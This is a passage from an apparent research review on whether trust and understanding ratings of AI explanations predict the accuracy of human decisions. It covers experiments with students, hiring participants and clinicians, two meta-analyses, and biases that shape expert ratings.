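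The third experiment had very different results. Eighty students answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right on six of them. Twenty students saw only the AI's answer and got 48.5% right, less than the 60% they would have got by always accepting it. The other three groups of 20 also saw either a language model's explanation, a human expert's explanation, or the probability the AI gave to each option.

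| Shown with the AI's answer | Understanding | Clarity | Trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's explanation | 4.40 | 4.40 | 4.45 | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 3.85 | 3.70 | 3.80 | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 3.26 | 3.74 | 4.00 | 47.0% |

In this experiment, the highest-rated explanation also led to the best decisions, by a wide margin. Students who saw it did better than the AI alone and corrected 47.5% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 27.5% for students who saw only the answer. However, students trusted the probabilities more than the expert's explanations, even though they were less accurate with the probabilities. Because the groups were small, none of the differences in trust was statistically reliable.

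Ratings and accuracy also agreed, though more loosely, in the second experiment, in which 100 students solved visual puzzles. Probabilities got the highest trust rating (4.54, against 3.95 for written explanations and 3.67 for heat maps) and the highest accuracy (60.5%). But accuracy did not differ reliably between any of the AI-assisted groups, so there was little difference for the ratings to predict.

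Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations helped with logic and not with shapes because a student can check a verbal argument directly against a verbal problem, but has to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. This fits the view that explanations help when people can use them to verify the advice. The difference could also have other causes, since the experiments used different AI models and the explanations may have differed in quality. If Cohen and colleagues are right, ratings should be a better guide for tasks in which the rater can check the explanation while reading it.

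### Trust that follows accuracy

Accuracy also affected trust in an experiment on hiring. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026), 218 people rated from 0% to 100% how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. About 40% of the participants had some experience of selecting staff. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score that supposedly came from an algorithm. Three scores were accurate, meaning they matched the average judgment of six graduate students in personnel psychology. The other three were 40% too low.

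After each applicant, participants rated their trust in the algorithm from 1 to 5. Trust averaged 2.97 for accurate scores and 2.53 for inaccurate ones. Participants also stayed closer to the accurate scores, differing from them by an average of 15 points, compared with 27 for the inaccurate ones. They therefore trusted and followed the algorithm more when it was accurate. However, the errors were large and all in the same direction, and participants saw three in a row, so the result may not hold for occasional, subtle mistakes.

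Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as work experience and English skills, had affected the score. When a score was inaccurate, the researchers made its chart wrong in the same direction. One chart showed an applicant's final grade and English skills strongly lowering her score, although her CV showed a good grade and fluent English. The researchers expected participants to notice such contradictions and reject the score.

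Instead, people who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who didn't. They also felt they understood the algorithm better (3.04 against 2.58), but their trust was almost the same (the correlation between seeing charts and trust was −.04). Trust ratings would therefore not have revealed the charts' harm, and ratings of understanding would have made the charts look like an improvement.

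This result deserves some caution because it came from an exploratory analysis and the researchers had predicted the opposite. They also report a p-value below .001 for the difference in the charts' effect between accurate and inaccurate scores, but their F value (7.40) corresponds to about .007. That is still fairly strong evidence, though the effect was small.

The study also reports a correlation between trust and the error in people's decisions, which is rare. When the algorithm's score was accurate, any distance between a person's judgment and the score was an error. This distance correlated at −.49 with trust, so more trusting people tended to make better judgments. When the score was wrong, the correlation was −.57, so more trusting people tended to stay closer to a bad score. Trust therefore helped with one set of applicants and probably hurt with the other, much like the trade-off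 that Srinivasan and Thomason saw among doctors.

How did participants know when to trust the algorithm less? Hunsicker and colleagues also asked whether it had returned the value they expected, and the answers statistically accounted for the whole effect of accuracy on trust. People seem to have formed a view from the CV and trusted the algorithm less when it disagreed. (The two ratings came from the same page and correlated at about −.7, so they may partly be the same rating under two names.)

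If trust works this way, it tracks the AI's accuracy only as far as the person's own judgment is accurate. Suppose the cardiologist who gets 70 of 100 heartbeats right on her own trusts the AI when it agrees with her and distrusts it when it doesn't. The AI is right on 56 of the 62 beats where they agree (90%) and on 24 of the 38 where they disagree (63%). Her trust is higher where the AI is more accurate, so a researcher would conclude that it is fairly well calibrated. But it doesn't help her decide, because she needs to know which of the 38 disagreements the AI is right about, and her trust is equally low in all of them. If she acts on it, she will still make all 30 of her mistakes.

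The hiring study could not have detected this problem, because all of the algorithm's surprising scores were wrong by design. Hunsicker and colleagues acknowledge that an AI can also surprise people by being right. An experiment would need both correct and incorrect surprising scores to show whether trust reflects anything beyond the person's first opinion.

### Two meta-analyses

Results differ between experiments, so averages over many studies are useful. Two meta-analyses provide such averages, one with trust as the outcome and the other with accuracy.

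Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI*, combined 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found an average correlation of about .20 between explainability and trust. This is weak by the usual standards, with explainability accounting for about 4% of the variation in trust. The results also varied widely. Based on the spread they report, the true correlation in a similar new study could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to .38.

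Some of the 90 correlations are also hard to interpret, because the analysis does not separate experiments that added or removed an explanation from surveys that asked people how explainable they found a system. In a survey, the halo effect alone could make ratings of explainability and trust correlate. The description of the sample is also somewhat inconsistent, since Atf and Lewis excluded qualitative studies but count 30 of the 90 as having measured trust with qualitative methods such as interviews.

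The other meta-analysis, by Haag (2026), finds that people who get AI advice with an explanation are 0.09 standard deviations more accurate than people who get the advice alone. In studies with a low risk of bias, the difference is 0.05 and not statistically significant.

These effects are very small. If people's accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 0.09 standard deviations is less than one point. A randomly chosen person with an explanation would do better than a randomly chosen person without one about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect. Assuming the same 10-point standard deviation, the gain from 68% to 74% in the food experiment was several times larger than average.

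The two results are hard to compare because the meta-analyses cover different sets of studies, with different tasks and people. A correlation of .20 corresponds to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations between two equal groups, which would mean that explanations raise trust more than four times as much as they raise accuracy. However, this conversion assumes that all 90 correlations come from comparisons between people with and without explanations.

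Nor can anyone work out from the two averages how trust and accuracy are related to each other. If explanations (E) correlate with trust (T) at r_ET and with accuracy (A) at r_EA, the correlation between trust and accuracy must lie within

r_ET × r_EA ± √((1 − r_ET²)(1 − r_EA²)).

An effect of 0.09 standard deviations corresponds to a correlation of about .045. If the other correlation is .20, the correlation between trusting an AI and using it well could be anywhere from −.97 to .99. The results of both meta-analyses could therefore be the same whether people who trust an AI more are much better at using it, much worse, or no different.

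A better meta-analysis would need studies that measured both trust and accuracy, to check whether the explanations that raised trust most also raised accuracy most. It could include the food and LSAT experiments, but their results would support different answers.

The two averages are still useful as a starting expectation. A developer who adds explanations to a system should expect somewhat higher trust ratings and almost no change in the accuracy of people's decisions. A rise in ratings is weak evidence that decisions have improved, because the developer should have expected it anyway.

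## Studies with domain experts

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online volunteers, who had little to check an AI's advice against. A dermatologist can examine the mole and a radiologist the scan, so their ratings might follow the quality of the advice more closely. Most studies that measure both ratings and performance in trained professionals come from medicine.

### Dermatologists diagnosing melanoma

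*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 116 clinicians, all but one of them dermatologists or dermatologists in training. Each clinician judged whether the skin lesions in 15 magnified photographs (one of them a repeat) were melanomas or harmless moles. They judged the same lesions in three rounds, at least two weeks apart. They worked alone in the first round, saw the AI's diagnosis in the second, and also saw an explanation in the third. The explanation named features that dermatologists look for, such as black dots at the edge of the lesion, and outlined where the AI had found them. In both rounds with AI, the clinicians rated their trust in each AI decision from 1 ("no trust") to 10 ("complete trust").

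| Help from the AI | Accuracy | Trust in the AI | Confidence in own diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | – | – |
| Diagnosis | 72.3% | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| Diagnosis and explanation | 73.2% | 7.0 | 7.8 |

(Accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that clinicians identified correctly. The trust and confidence figures are calculated from averages that the paper gives for subgroups of images.)

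The AI's diagnosis raised accuracy by about six points. The explanation added less than one point, which could easily be due to chance (p = .34). Fifty-two clinicians did better with the explanation than with the diagnosis alone, 34 did worse and 30 did the same. Trust and confidence both rose reliably.

The paper reports a 17.5% increase in trust, but average trust rose by only 3% to 7%, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. The difference is probably because the researchers averaged the percentage changes for individual images. For example, if a doctor's trust rises from 4 to 8 on one image and falls from 8 to 4 on another, the changes are +100% and −50%. Their average is +25%, although her average trust is still 6.

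Some of the increase may also be unrelated to the explanations, which always came in the third round, after the clinicians had already seen the lesions twice and used the AI once. No group saw the AI's diagnosis twice without an explanation.

Trust depended far more on agreement than on explanations. It averaged 7.55 when the clinician's diagnosis matched the AI's and 4.80 when it didn't, even though the AI was usually right when they disagreed. In the third round, they disagreed in 20.5% of cases, and the AI was right in 81% of all cases, compared with 73% for clinicians. Because there were only two possible diagnoses, exactly one side was right in each disagreement. The AI must therefore have been right and the clinician wrong in about 14% of all cases, and the reverse in about 6%. So roughly 70% of the AI diagnoses that clinicians rejected and gave low trust ratings were correct.

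The explanations also stated whether the AI had found strong evidence for its diagnosis or only some evidence. Average trust was 6.95 for diagnoses with strong evidence and 6.96 for those with only some, so this information seems not to have affected the ratings.

Chanda and colleagues also tested whether clinicians trusted the AI more when its reasons resembled their own. In the first round, clinicians had picked their reasons from a fixed list of features, and the AI's explanations used the same list. The researchers measured overlap as twice the number of shared reasons divided by the total number of reasons the clinician and the AI gave. If a clinician gives two reasons and the AI gives three, with one in common, the overlap is 2/5, or .4. Among images where the clinician and the AI made the same diagnosis, the correlation between overlap and trust was .087, so overlap accounted for less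 than 1% of the variation in trust.

The correlation between clinicians' trust in the AI and how closely their reasons matched its reasons was .23 for melanomas and −.10 for moles. For moles, the AI's most common reason was "melanoma simulator" (a mole that looks like a melanoma), and many clinicians did not share that view. Any preference the clinicians had for their own reasoning had little influence on their trust here. The correlation also doesn't show whether they trusted the AI more when it was right, since a clinician and the AI can give the same reason and both be wrong.

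### Confidence that fits correctness

The dermatologists became more confident without becoming more accurate. Whether this is a problem depends on which diagnoses they became more confident about. An explanation can be useful without correcting any diagnoses if it makes doctors more confident in the right ones and less confident in the wrong ones.

Suppose two dermatologists each diagnose 100 lesions and get 73 right. The first is equally confident about all of them. The second is confident about 60, of which 57 are right, and unsure about 40, of which 16 are right. If each can send 40 lesions to a colleague for a second opinion, the second sends the 40 she is unsure about, which include 24 of her 27 mistakes. The first has to choose at random and will send about 11 of her 27 mistakes. More of the second dermatologist's patients will therefore end up with a correct diagnosis, even though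 the two are equally accurate on their own.

Chanda and colleagues do not report whether confidence rose more for correct diagnoses than for incorrect ones, so the increase could be helpful or harmful. Two small studies are discouraging. Gallée and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Ud Din and colleagues, found that explanations made six clinicians more confident whether the AI's prediction was right or wrong. Cabitza and colleagues (2020) had 13 radiologists evaluate knee images and found no association between confidence and accuracy.

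The melanoma study also shows that judging a doctor's decision by accuracy alone can be misleading. Clinicians chose between "melanoma", "nevus (leave in)" and "nevus (excise)", where a nevus is a mole. The researchers counted both nevus options as the same diagnosis, so a doctor who mistook a melanoma for a suspicious mole and chose to remove it was marked wrong, although a laboratory would then normally examine the tissue and find the cancer.

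### Clinicians reading breast scans

In the melanoma study, explanations raised trust and left accuracy about the same. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians’ Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, instead found unchanged trust and lower accuracy. In their study, 28 clinicians, including 17 radiologists and five oncologists, classified breast scans as healthy, benign or malignant, first alone and then with four versions of an AI system, each giving more information than the one before. They judged ten images in each condition and answered "How much do you trust the AI system?" on a five-point scale after every image with AI help. At the end, they also rated how accurate they thought each version's answers had been.

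| What the AI displayed | Trust | Perceived accuracy of the AI | Clinicians' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested diagnosis | 3.03 | 3.04 | 73.6% |
| Diagnosis and probabilities | 2.98 | 2.72 | 74.1% |
| The same, plus tumour location | 3.09 | 3.00 | 66.3% |
| The same, with two confidence levels for the location | 2.89 | 2.79 | 66.8% |

Adding the tumour's location reduced the clinicians' accuracy by about seven points compared with the suggestion alone (p = .005). Trust did not differ significantly between the four versions, so a hospital that surveyed only trust would have concluded that they were about equally good. Perceived accuracy would not have helped the hospital choose either, because that rating dropped when the AI added probabilities, which did not reduce the clinicians' accuracy, and recovered when the AI added the location.

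The seven points amount to less than one image per clinician. Everyone saw the versions in the same order, so tiredness could have lowered accuracy in the last two versions. The paper also doesn't report whether the ten images were the same each time or how often the AI was right about them.

Rezaeian and colleagues also scored accuracy in an unusual way. Participants rated how much they agreed with each AI suggestion, and if the rating was above neutral, the researchers counted the AI's answer as the participant's own. Participants chose a diagnosis themselves only if they disagreed. A clinician who mildly agreed with "benign" but would have said "malignant" if asked directly therefore counted as having said "benign".

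The study's strongest correlation, .85, is between trust and agreement with the AI. This is consistent with the melanoma study, in which trust also depended on agreement. But participants gave the two ratings together for the same image, and neither rating shows whether the AI's suggestion was correct.

### Specialists scoring sleep recordings

Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, studied eight professionals who score overnight sleep recordings, all with at least four years of experience. Each professional marked arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep that show up in the brain waves, in about three hours of each of four recordings. For two recordings, they saw the AI's suggestions from the start. For the other two, they scored alone first and then used the suggestions to check their work. Within each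 pair, one recording came with explanations and the other without. The explanations included the AI's confidence over time and a display of the signals that had most influenced each suggestion.

At the end, the specialists rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 10. They gave it 8.8 with explanations and 7.3 without. They rated their confidence in their manual scoring at 8.4, so on average they trusted the AI with explanations slightly more than their own scoring.

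Performance is harder to summarise. Kraft and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of marked events that are real) with recall (the share of real events that the specialist marked):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| AI suggestions | Explanations | Specialists' F1 | AI's own F1 on that recording | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After manual scoring | No | .52 | .75 | .69 |
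| After manual scoring | Yes | .59 | .66 | .90 |
| From the start | No | .58 | .74 | .78 |
| From the start | Yes | .54 | .64 | .84 |

The paper's main claim for explanations comes from the last column, where the ratio was about 18% higher with explanations on average and 30% higher when the AI was used after manual scoring. The specialists' actual scores were better with explanations in one case and worse in the other.

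The two columns disagree because each condition used a different recording, and the AI happened to do worse on both recordings that came with explanations. The ratio divides by the AI's score, so it rises when the AI does badly, even for a specialist who ignores the AI completely. Since everyone scored the same recording in a given condition, the study cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of the recordings.

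It also matters who decides what counts as an arousal. The scores in the table use marks made by the clinic's own staff, and the AI had learned from that clinic's marks. By this standard, checking against the AI raised the specialists' average F1 from .42 to .56. Kraft and colleagues also built a consensus from the marks of all eight participants and the clinic's scorer. By that standard, average F1 was .57 both before and after the specialists consulted the AI. They found more of the real arousals but also accepted more false ones. (The consensus somewhat favours unaided scoring, because the researchers built it from the participants' unaided marks.)

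The specialists barely agreed on where the arousals were, with an average kappa of .12 between pairs. High trust was therefore associated with closer agreement with one clinic's scoring habits, and it isn't clear that this agreement made anyone's scoring more correct.

One specialist's comments were especially inconsistent with their results. The specialist praised the AI for having "95% correctly marked", accepted most of its suggestions and had the lowest precision of the eight. After the AI check, the share of this specialist's marks that matched the consensus fell from 26% to 24%, and the number of false marks rose from 156 to 236.

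The 95% has some basis, since the AI found 96% of the arousals in the consensus. But only 35% of its marks were consensus arousals, and only 62% were right even by the clinic's standard. The specialist seems to have mistaken an AI that rarely misses an arousal for one whose suggestions are rarely wrong. A general question about trust doesn't distinguish between believing that the AI misses little and believing that its suggestions are right, though only the second belief justifies accepting every suggestion.

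The same specialist also benefited from trusting the AI. In the condition with suggestions from the start and no explanations, they looked only at the places the AI had marked and finished in five minutes, compared with a median of 18. The AI did well on that recording, and the specialist's count of arousals was the best of the eight.

Other ratings were also poor guides to performance. One participant reported scoring much faster with explanations but took about twice as long with them when checking earlier work. Six of the eight wanted the AI's suggestions from the start, although their arousal counts were closer to the clinic's when they scored alone first.

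The specialists rated the explanations' plausibility at 8.5 out of 10, and all eight found them completely understandable. Yet according to the explanations, the AI relied most on breathing movements and pulse, while the official guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the brain waves. At least one specialist noticed that the AI relied on very different data than a human scorer would. The others may have noticed too and decided it didn't matter.

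### Deliberately biased advice

Experts can be too trusting, so it would help if explanations made bad advice easier to spot. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in a randomised experiment with 457 hospital clinicians in the United States, who diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure from written cases with chest X-rays. Without AI help, they were right 73.0% of the time. They also saw predictions from a standard AI model and from deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps explaining the predictions.

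| Change in accuracy compared with no AI | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, so clinicians had a chance to notice that something was wrong. But with these explanations, they regained only about two of the 11 points of accuracy they had lost, and even that gain could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). The experiment measured accuracy, not trust, so it doesn't show whether clinicians felt more suspicious of the biased models.

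An experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) had a similar result. According to Ud Din and colleagues, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical details made them less likely to follow incorrect suggestions. In both experiments, trained clinicians could see the evidence but mostly did not use it to catch the error.

### Counting studies

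Reviews of research with clinicians look more favourable. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) covers ten studies. Five found that explanations increased clinicians' trust, three found no effect, and two found that the effect depended on the explanation. In one of those two, Naiseh and colleagues (2023) had 41 practitioners review AI recommendations for chemotherapy. Explanations made them more inclined to accept the recommendations but did not help them spot the incorrect ones.

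In the larger imaging review by Ud Din and colleagues, trust or confidence increased in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly (73%), and decisions improved in 23 of the 34 that measured them directly (68%). These totals don't show whether trust and decisions improved in the same studies. The review's lists of studies imply that 24 studies measured both, but the review doesn't report how the two results were paired. Based on the totals alone, both could have improved in as few as 4 studies or as many as 23.

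It's also unclear how many of the 23 improvements came from explanations. The review includes comparisons with either AI without explanations or no AI at all, and its totals do not separate the two, so some of the gains may be due to the AI's answers alone.

One example from the review, listed among its positive results, is an experiment by Jin and colleagues (2024) in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours from 25 MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The prediction accounts for 5.2 points of the 6-point gain, and the remaining 0.8 was not statistically significant. The heat maps led neurosurgeons to change some of their decisions, and 31% of those changes were incorrect. The split was almost the same in the melanoma experiment, where the AI's diagnosis accounted for 6.1 of the 7 points.

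The review reports 34 results on decisions, but only 30 of its 51 studies measured diagnostic behaviour. At least four of the 34 must therefore come from the other 21 studies, so those results may not be based on observed decisions.

Study quality is also a problem. Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias, and the largest of these, with 118 participants, tested laypeople. In another of the eight, Carlile and colleagues (2020) gave 45 emergency physicians an AI system with heat maps for chest X-rays in routine care during the COVID-19 pandemic. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. A separate clinical trial at three centres found that an explainable system for grading narrowed neck arteries improved diagnoses, so the results in real clinics are also mixed.

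### Does expertise make ratings better guides?

The dermatologists, like the participants in the hiring experiment, trusted the AI more when it agreed with them. In theory, this kind of trust should be a better guide to whether the AI is right when the user's own judgment is better. The table takes the example of the cardiologist who is right 70% of the time and the AI that is right 80% of the time, and adds users who are better or worse at the task. It assumes that the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the user's.

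| User's own accuracy | AI right when they agree | AI right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 86% | 73% |
| 70% | 90% | 63% |
| 80% | 94% | 50% |
| 90% | 97% | 31% |

More accurate users are better at trusting right advice and distrusting wrong advice. But a user should reject advice she distrusts only if she is more accurate than the AI, which in this example means more than 80% accurate. The clinicians in the melanoma study were trained specialists, but they were less accurate than the AI on these images. As AI systems improve, fewer experts will be more accurate than the AI, and an expert's distrust will become a weaker sign that the AI is wrong.

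Some evidence links expert ratings to decision quality. The review by Ud Din and colleagues describes three studies of AI systems that look for prostate cancer on MRI scans. In one, ten radiologists rated heat maps and similar explanations poorly for trust, clarity and usefulness, mainly because the explanations highlighted the wrong places. In a companion study, also with ten radiologists, such explanations did not help them detect more lesions. In the third, seven radiologists gave good ratings to explanations based on medical concepts and scored the scans more accurately when using them. The ratings and the results match across the three studies, but the panels were tiny and the designs differed.

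Other evidence suggests that experts misjudge what they get from an explanation. When researchers tested 27 ophthalmologists on six kinds of AI output, the doctors often understood less than they thought they did. Kraft and colleagues cite research by Gaube and colleagues (2021) on clinicians who reported scepticism about AI advice and relied on it anyway. In the breast scan study, participants aged 55 and over rated the AI as more accurate than younger participants did, but their own accuracy did not differ reliably. (Only five of the 28 were in that age group.)

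Studies also conflict on how expertise affects who benefits from explanations. In another experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2023), summarised by Rosenbacke and colleagues, 117 internal and emergency physicians and 106 radiologists read X-rays with or without marks showing where the problem was. The marks made the non-radiologists more accurate (p = .042), but the gain for radiologists was not significant (p = .12). These p-values alone do not establish that the groups differed, which would require comparing their gains directly. The marks had little or no effect on trust, so trust ratings would not have revealed the non-radiologists' improvement.

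In the melanoma study, by contrast, Chanda and colleagues found that clinicians more experienced at examining magnified skin images gained more from the explanations, although the correlation was only .20. Clinicians who rarely examined such images had the highest accuracy with the AI's diagnosis alone and lost the most when the explanations were added. The two studies' results may differ because anyone with medical training can follow a mark on an X-ray, while the melanoma explanations used specialist vocabulary.

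None of these results directly show whether experts' trust ratings track the AI's accuracy better than other people's do. To find out, researchers would have to give experts and novices the same cases and compare how much more each group trusts the AI when it is right than when it is wrong. Chanda and colleagues have published their anonymised data, with a trust rating and a diagnosis for each image, so researchers could similarly compare experienced and less experienced dermatologists without a new experiment.

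The case for relying on expert ratings is currently strongest when the expert is clearly better than the AI at the task and can see what the explanation refers to, for example when a heat map misses a lesion. It is weaker for subtle errors and for tasks where the AI outperforms the expert. It is weakest when experts disagree about the right answer, because even a well-founded rating may reflect only one school of practice.

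### Professionals outside medicine

Much less evidence exists for other professions. Rezaeian and colleagues mention a study of spacecraft docking by Niu and colleagues (2018), in which automation improved the performance of both novices and experts. The experts' trust was linked to measures of performance such as control error. This suggests that experts can base their trust on performance when the task gives them quick, measurable feedback. A pilot sees within minutes whether the spacecraft is drifting, whereas a dermatologist may wait days for a laboratory result or never hear what happened to the patient. However, the study concerned automation in general and did not test explanations.

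The hiring experiment included people with some experience of selecting staff, and the bird experiment included skilled birdwatchers, but neither tested professionals doing their own jobs. There seem to be few experiments in which engineers, lawyers or financial analysts both rate explanations and make decisions that researchers can score. Someone who wants to know whether engineers' ratings of an AI system predict their decisions therefore has to extrapolate from studies of doctors, whose results differ between specialties.

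## Biases that move expert ratings

The quality of an explanation is only one influence on the score an expert gives it. Her score for explanation A is roughly the sum of three parts:

score = quality of A + her bias towards all explanations + her bias towards A in particular.

When an expert rates two explanations and researchers subtract one score from the other, her general generosity cancels out, but any bias specific to one explanation remains. An expert who is generous to everything can therefore still rank the two correctly, unless her scores bunch at the top of the scale. A survey of a single system has no second score to subtract, so its ratings contain both kinds of bias in full.

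### The halo effect

The halo effect can raise an expert's ratings of all explanations or of only one. If a cardiologist's good impression comes from her opinion of AI in general, she scores every explanation higher. If it comes from the layout of one report, she scores that report higher on every item, including clarity, correctness and usefulness.

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Painting the Black Box White*, studied 44 cardiologists in Siena, 25 residents (doctors still training in the specialty) and 19 specialists. The cardiologists diagnosed 20 heart traces with the help of a simulated AI, which gave a diagnosis and a short written explanation for each. Six of the AI's diagnoses were wrong, and eight of its explanations were wrong or did not quite fit the case. The cardiologists rated each explanation for comprehensibility, usefulness and appropriateness (whether it was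 relevant, plausible and correct).

The three ratings correlated at .80 to .86, much like the trust sliders in the melanoma experiment with laypeople. Some correlation is expected, because an explanation has to be understandable to be useful. But an explanation can be easy to understand and wrong, and the average of the three ratings was almost the same for right and wrong explanations. The difference was 0.06 on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (complete separation). The preprint, *Painting the black box white* by Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues (2022), gives 0.15. Neither difference is statistically significant. Either a halo effect or a failure to notice the errors would produce this result.

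Cabitza and colleagues doubt that a halo effect influenced the ratings. The cardiologists' ratings of explanation quality correlated at only .27 with their trust in AI beforehand, but at .71 with their trust afterwards. The researchers infer that the cardiologists judged the explanations on their merits. But with 44 people, the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about −.03 to .52, so prior trust may have affected the ratings a fair amount. A good impression formed during the task could also have raised both the quality ratings and the final trust.

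Collecting ratings in stages can limit the halo effect. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), four senior clinicians compared pairs of explanations without knowing which method had produced them. They scored reasoning and actionability, then locked those scores before opening further material to judge faithfulness. This kept their view of faithfulness from influencing the earlier scores, but influence in the other direction was still possible. Having a different group of raters score each quality would prevent both.

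### Habits of answering

Some people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, a bias survey researchers call acquiescence. A likely reason is that agreeing is quicker and more polite than working out an objection. The evidence for this bias comes from general survey research, and its size among experts rating AI explanations is unknown. All five statements in the CLARITY-AI survey were favourable to the system, so any acquiescence among the 12 cardiologists raised the system's ratings.

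Balancing favourable and unfavourable statements reduces the effect of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. If a rater moves half a point towards agreement on every item, the shifts cancel when researchers reverse the scores for the unfavourable half. However, negative statements can create a factor of their own, as they may have done in the Jian scale. It may be simpler to ask how clear the explanation is, with options from "very unclear" to "very clear". Acquiescence mostly shifts all scores equally, so it leaves comparisons intact.

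General survey research also finds that people adjust their answers to please researchers or make a good impression. A cardiologist may rate a system higher because a colleague built it or because she wants to appear modern, or lower because she wants to appear cautious.

In *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues (2026) surveyed 68 clinicians as a reflection exercise in a course on medical teaching. Each clinician read a scenario about AI. On a five-point scale, they agreed more with putting explainability before trust (3.57 to 4.00, depending on the scenario) than with the reverse (2.42 to 2.65). They may well believe this, but the setting could also have encouraged that answer, because a teaching course would tend to approve of it.

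Raters feel less pressure to rate a system favourably when they answer anonymously and the person collecting their answers has no stake in it. Raters who compare two explanations also shouldn't know which one the research team developed, because any wish to please the team would lead them to favour it.

Raters also use the same scale differently. Suppose Dr Evans gives explanation A a 5 and B a 4, while the stricter Dr Fox gives them 3 and 2. Both prefer A by one point. But if Dr Evans had rated only B and Dr Fox only A, B would have scored higher, 4 to 3. Having every expert rate every explanation and comparing scores within each person solves this problem.

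Some differences in rating style remain even when experts choose between explanations directly. The four clinicians in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* did this, and some declared ties more readily than others. They also disagreed about substance. When two clinicians both picked a winner for reasoning, they agreed 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Practice on shared examples, with a written rule for what counts as a tie, would reduce only the differences in style.

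### Biases that lower ratings

A specialist may feel that an AI system that does part of her work devalues her skills, and she may then look harder for faults in it. Moldt and colleagues measured this sense of threat to professional identity in 93 medical students and 65 clinicians, and the average was 3.13 out of 5. People who expected more practical benefits from AI did not report reliably less threat, so someone can expect a tool to be useful and still feel threatened by it.

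The survey did not test whether people who feel threatened give explanations lower ratings, so this bias is plausible but unmeasured. This bias also may not explain why senior doctors tend to rate AI lower than junior doctors do, because the students felt about 0.7 standard deviations more threatened than the clinicians.

Fear of liability is another plausible cause of low ratings. A doctor who will have to answer for a mistake has a reason not to say she is comfortable with a tool, even if she finds its explanations clear. In the same survey, respondents were on average neutral (3.00) about whether legal or ethical problems with AI would threaten their professional reputation. Again, this is not evidence of an effect on explanation ratings. Researchers can reduce this bias by asking about the explanation and about willingness to use the system in separate items. They could also tell a random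 half of the raters that the hospital bears responsibility for errors, and compare the two groups' ratings.

The third bias is algorithm aversion, which is better documented in general research on AI. *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains* describes it as a preference for human judgment among people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes, even when the algorithm is more accurate on average. Researchers can test for it by giving experts the same written explanation and telling some that it came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI.

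All three biases should affect most AI explanations in much the same way, so comparing the ratings of two AI explanations is fairly reliable. Comparing the ratings of an AI's report and a colleague's is reliable only if the raters don't know which is which.

### Early cases

Because of algorithm aversion, an error on the first case may lower trust in everything that follows, so the order of cases matters. Cabitza and colleagues guarded against this by making the AI's diagnosis and explanation correct in each of the first five cases. The AI was right on 14 of the 20 cases overall, so it was right on only 9 of the remaining 15, or 60%. The first five cases may have given the cardiologists too good an impression of the AI, which could account for some of the rise in trust over the study.

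*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants who reported more trust on one case tended to report more on the next. The earlier case may have influenced the later one, but the same pattern would appear if some people consistently give higher ratings than others. Trust declined over one series of cases but not the other, so the effect of position seems to depend on the cases.

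The best control is to show each expert the explanations in a different random order. Individual ratings may still depend on what came before, but no explanation benefits systematically. A fixed order favours whichever explanations follow a good run.

### Agreement with the expert's own view

Experts give higher ratings to conclusions they already hold, as the dermatologists did when the AI's diagnosis matched theirs. This becomes a bias when an expert marks down the explanation of a correct diagnosis because she missed that diagnosis herself.

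In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, trust in the AI's recommendation correlated with agreement at .59 for lung cancer and .70 for liver cancer. But the researchers measured agreement from decisions the evaluators made after seeing the advice, so the correlations mix cases where evaluators approved of advice that matched their own view with cases where they were persuaded by advice that didn't.

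People may also prefer familiar reasons. In an experiment reported in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022), participants agreed with the AI 91% of the time when its explanation fitted their intuitions and 25% of the time when it conflicted with their sense of which factors mattered. Another group, who saw anonymised information and so had no intuitions to apply, agreed with the AI 71% of the time, compared with 54% for people who saw the ordinary version.

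Such a preference can lead people to favour the less useful explanation. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), similar examples supported decisions better than highlighted factors did, but 11 participants preferred the factors and 10 preferred the examples. One participant liked to see whether the main factors were "aligned with what my thought process was".

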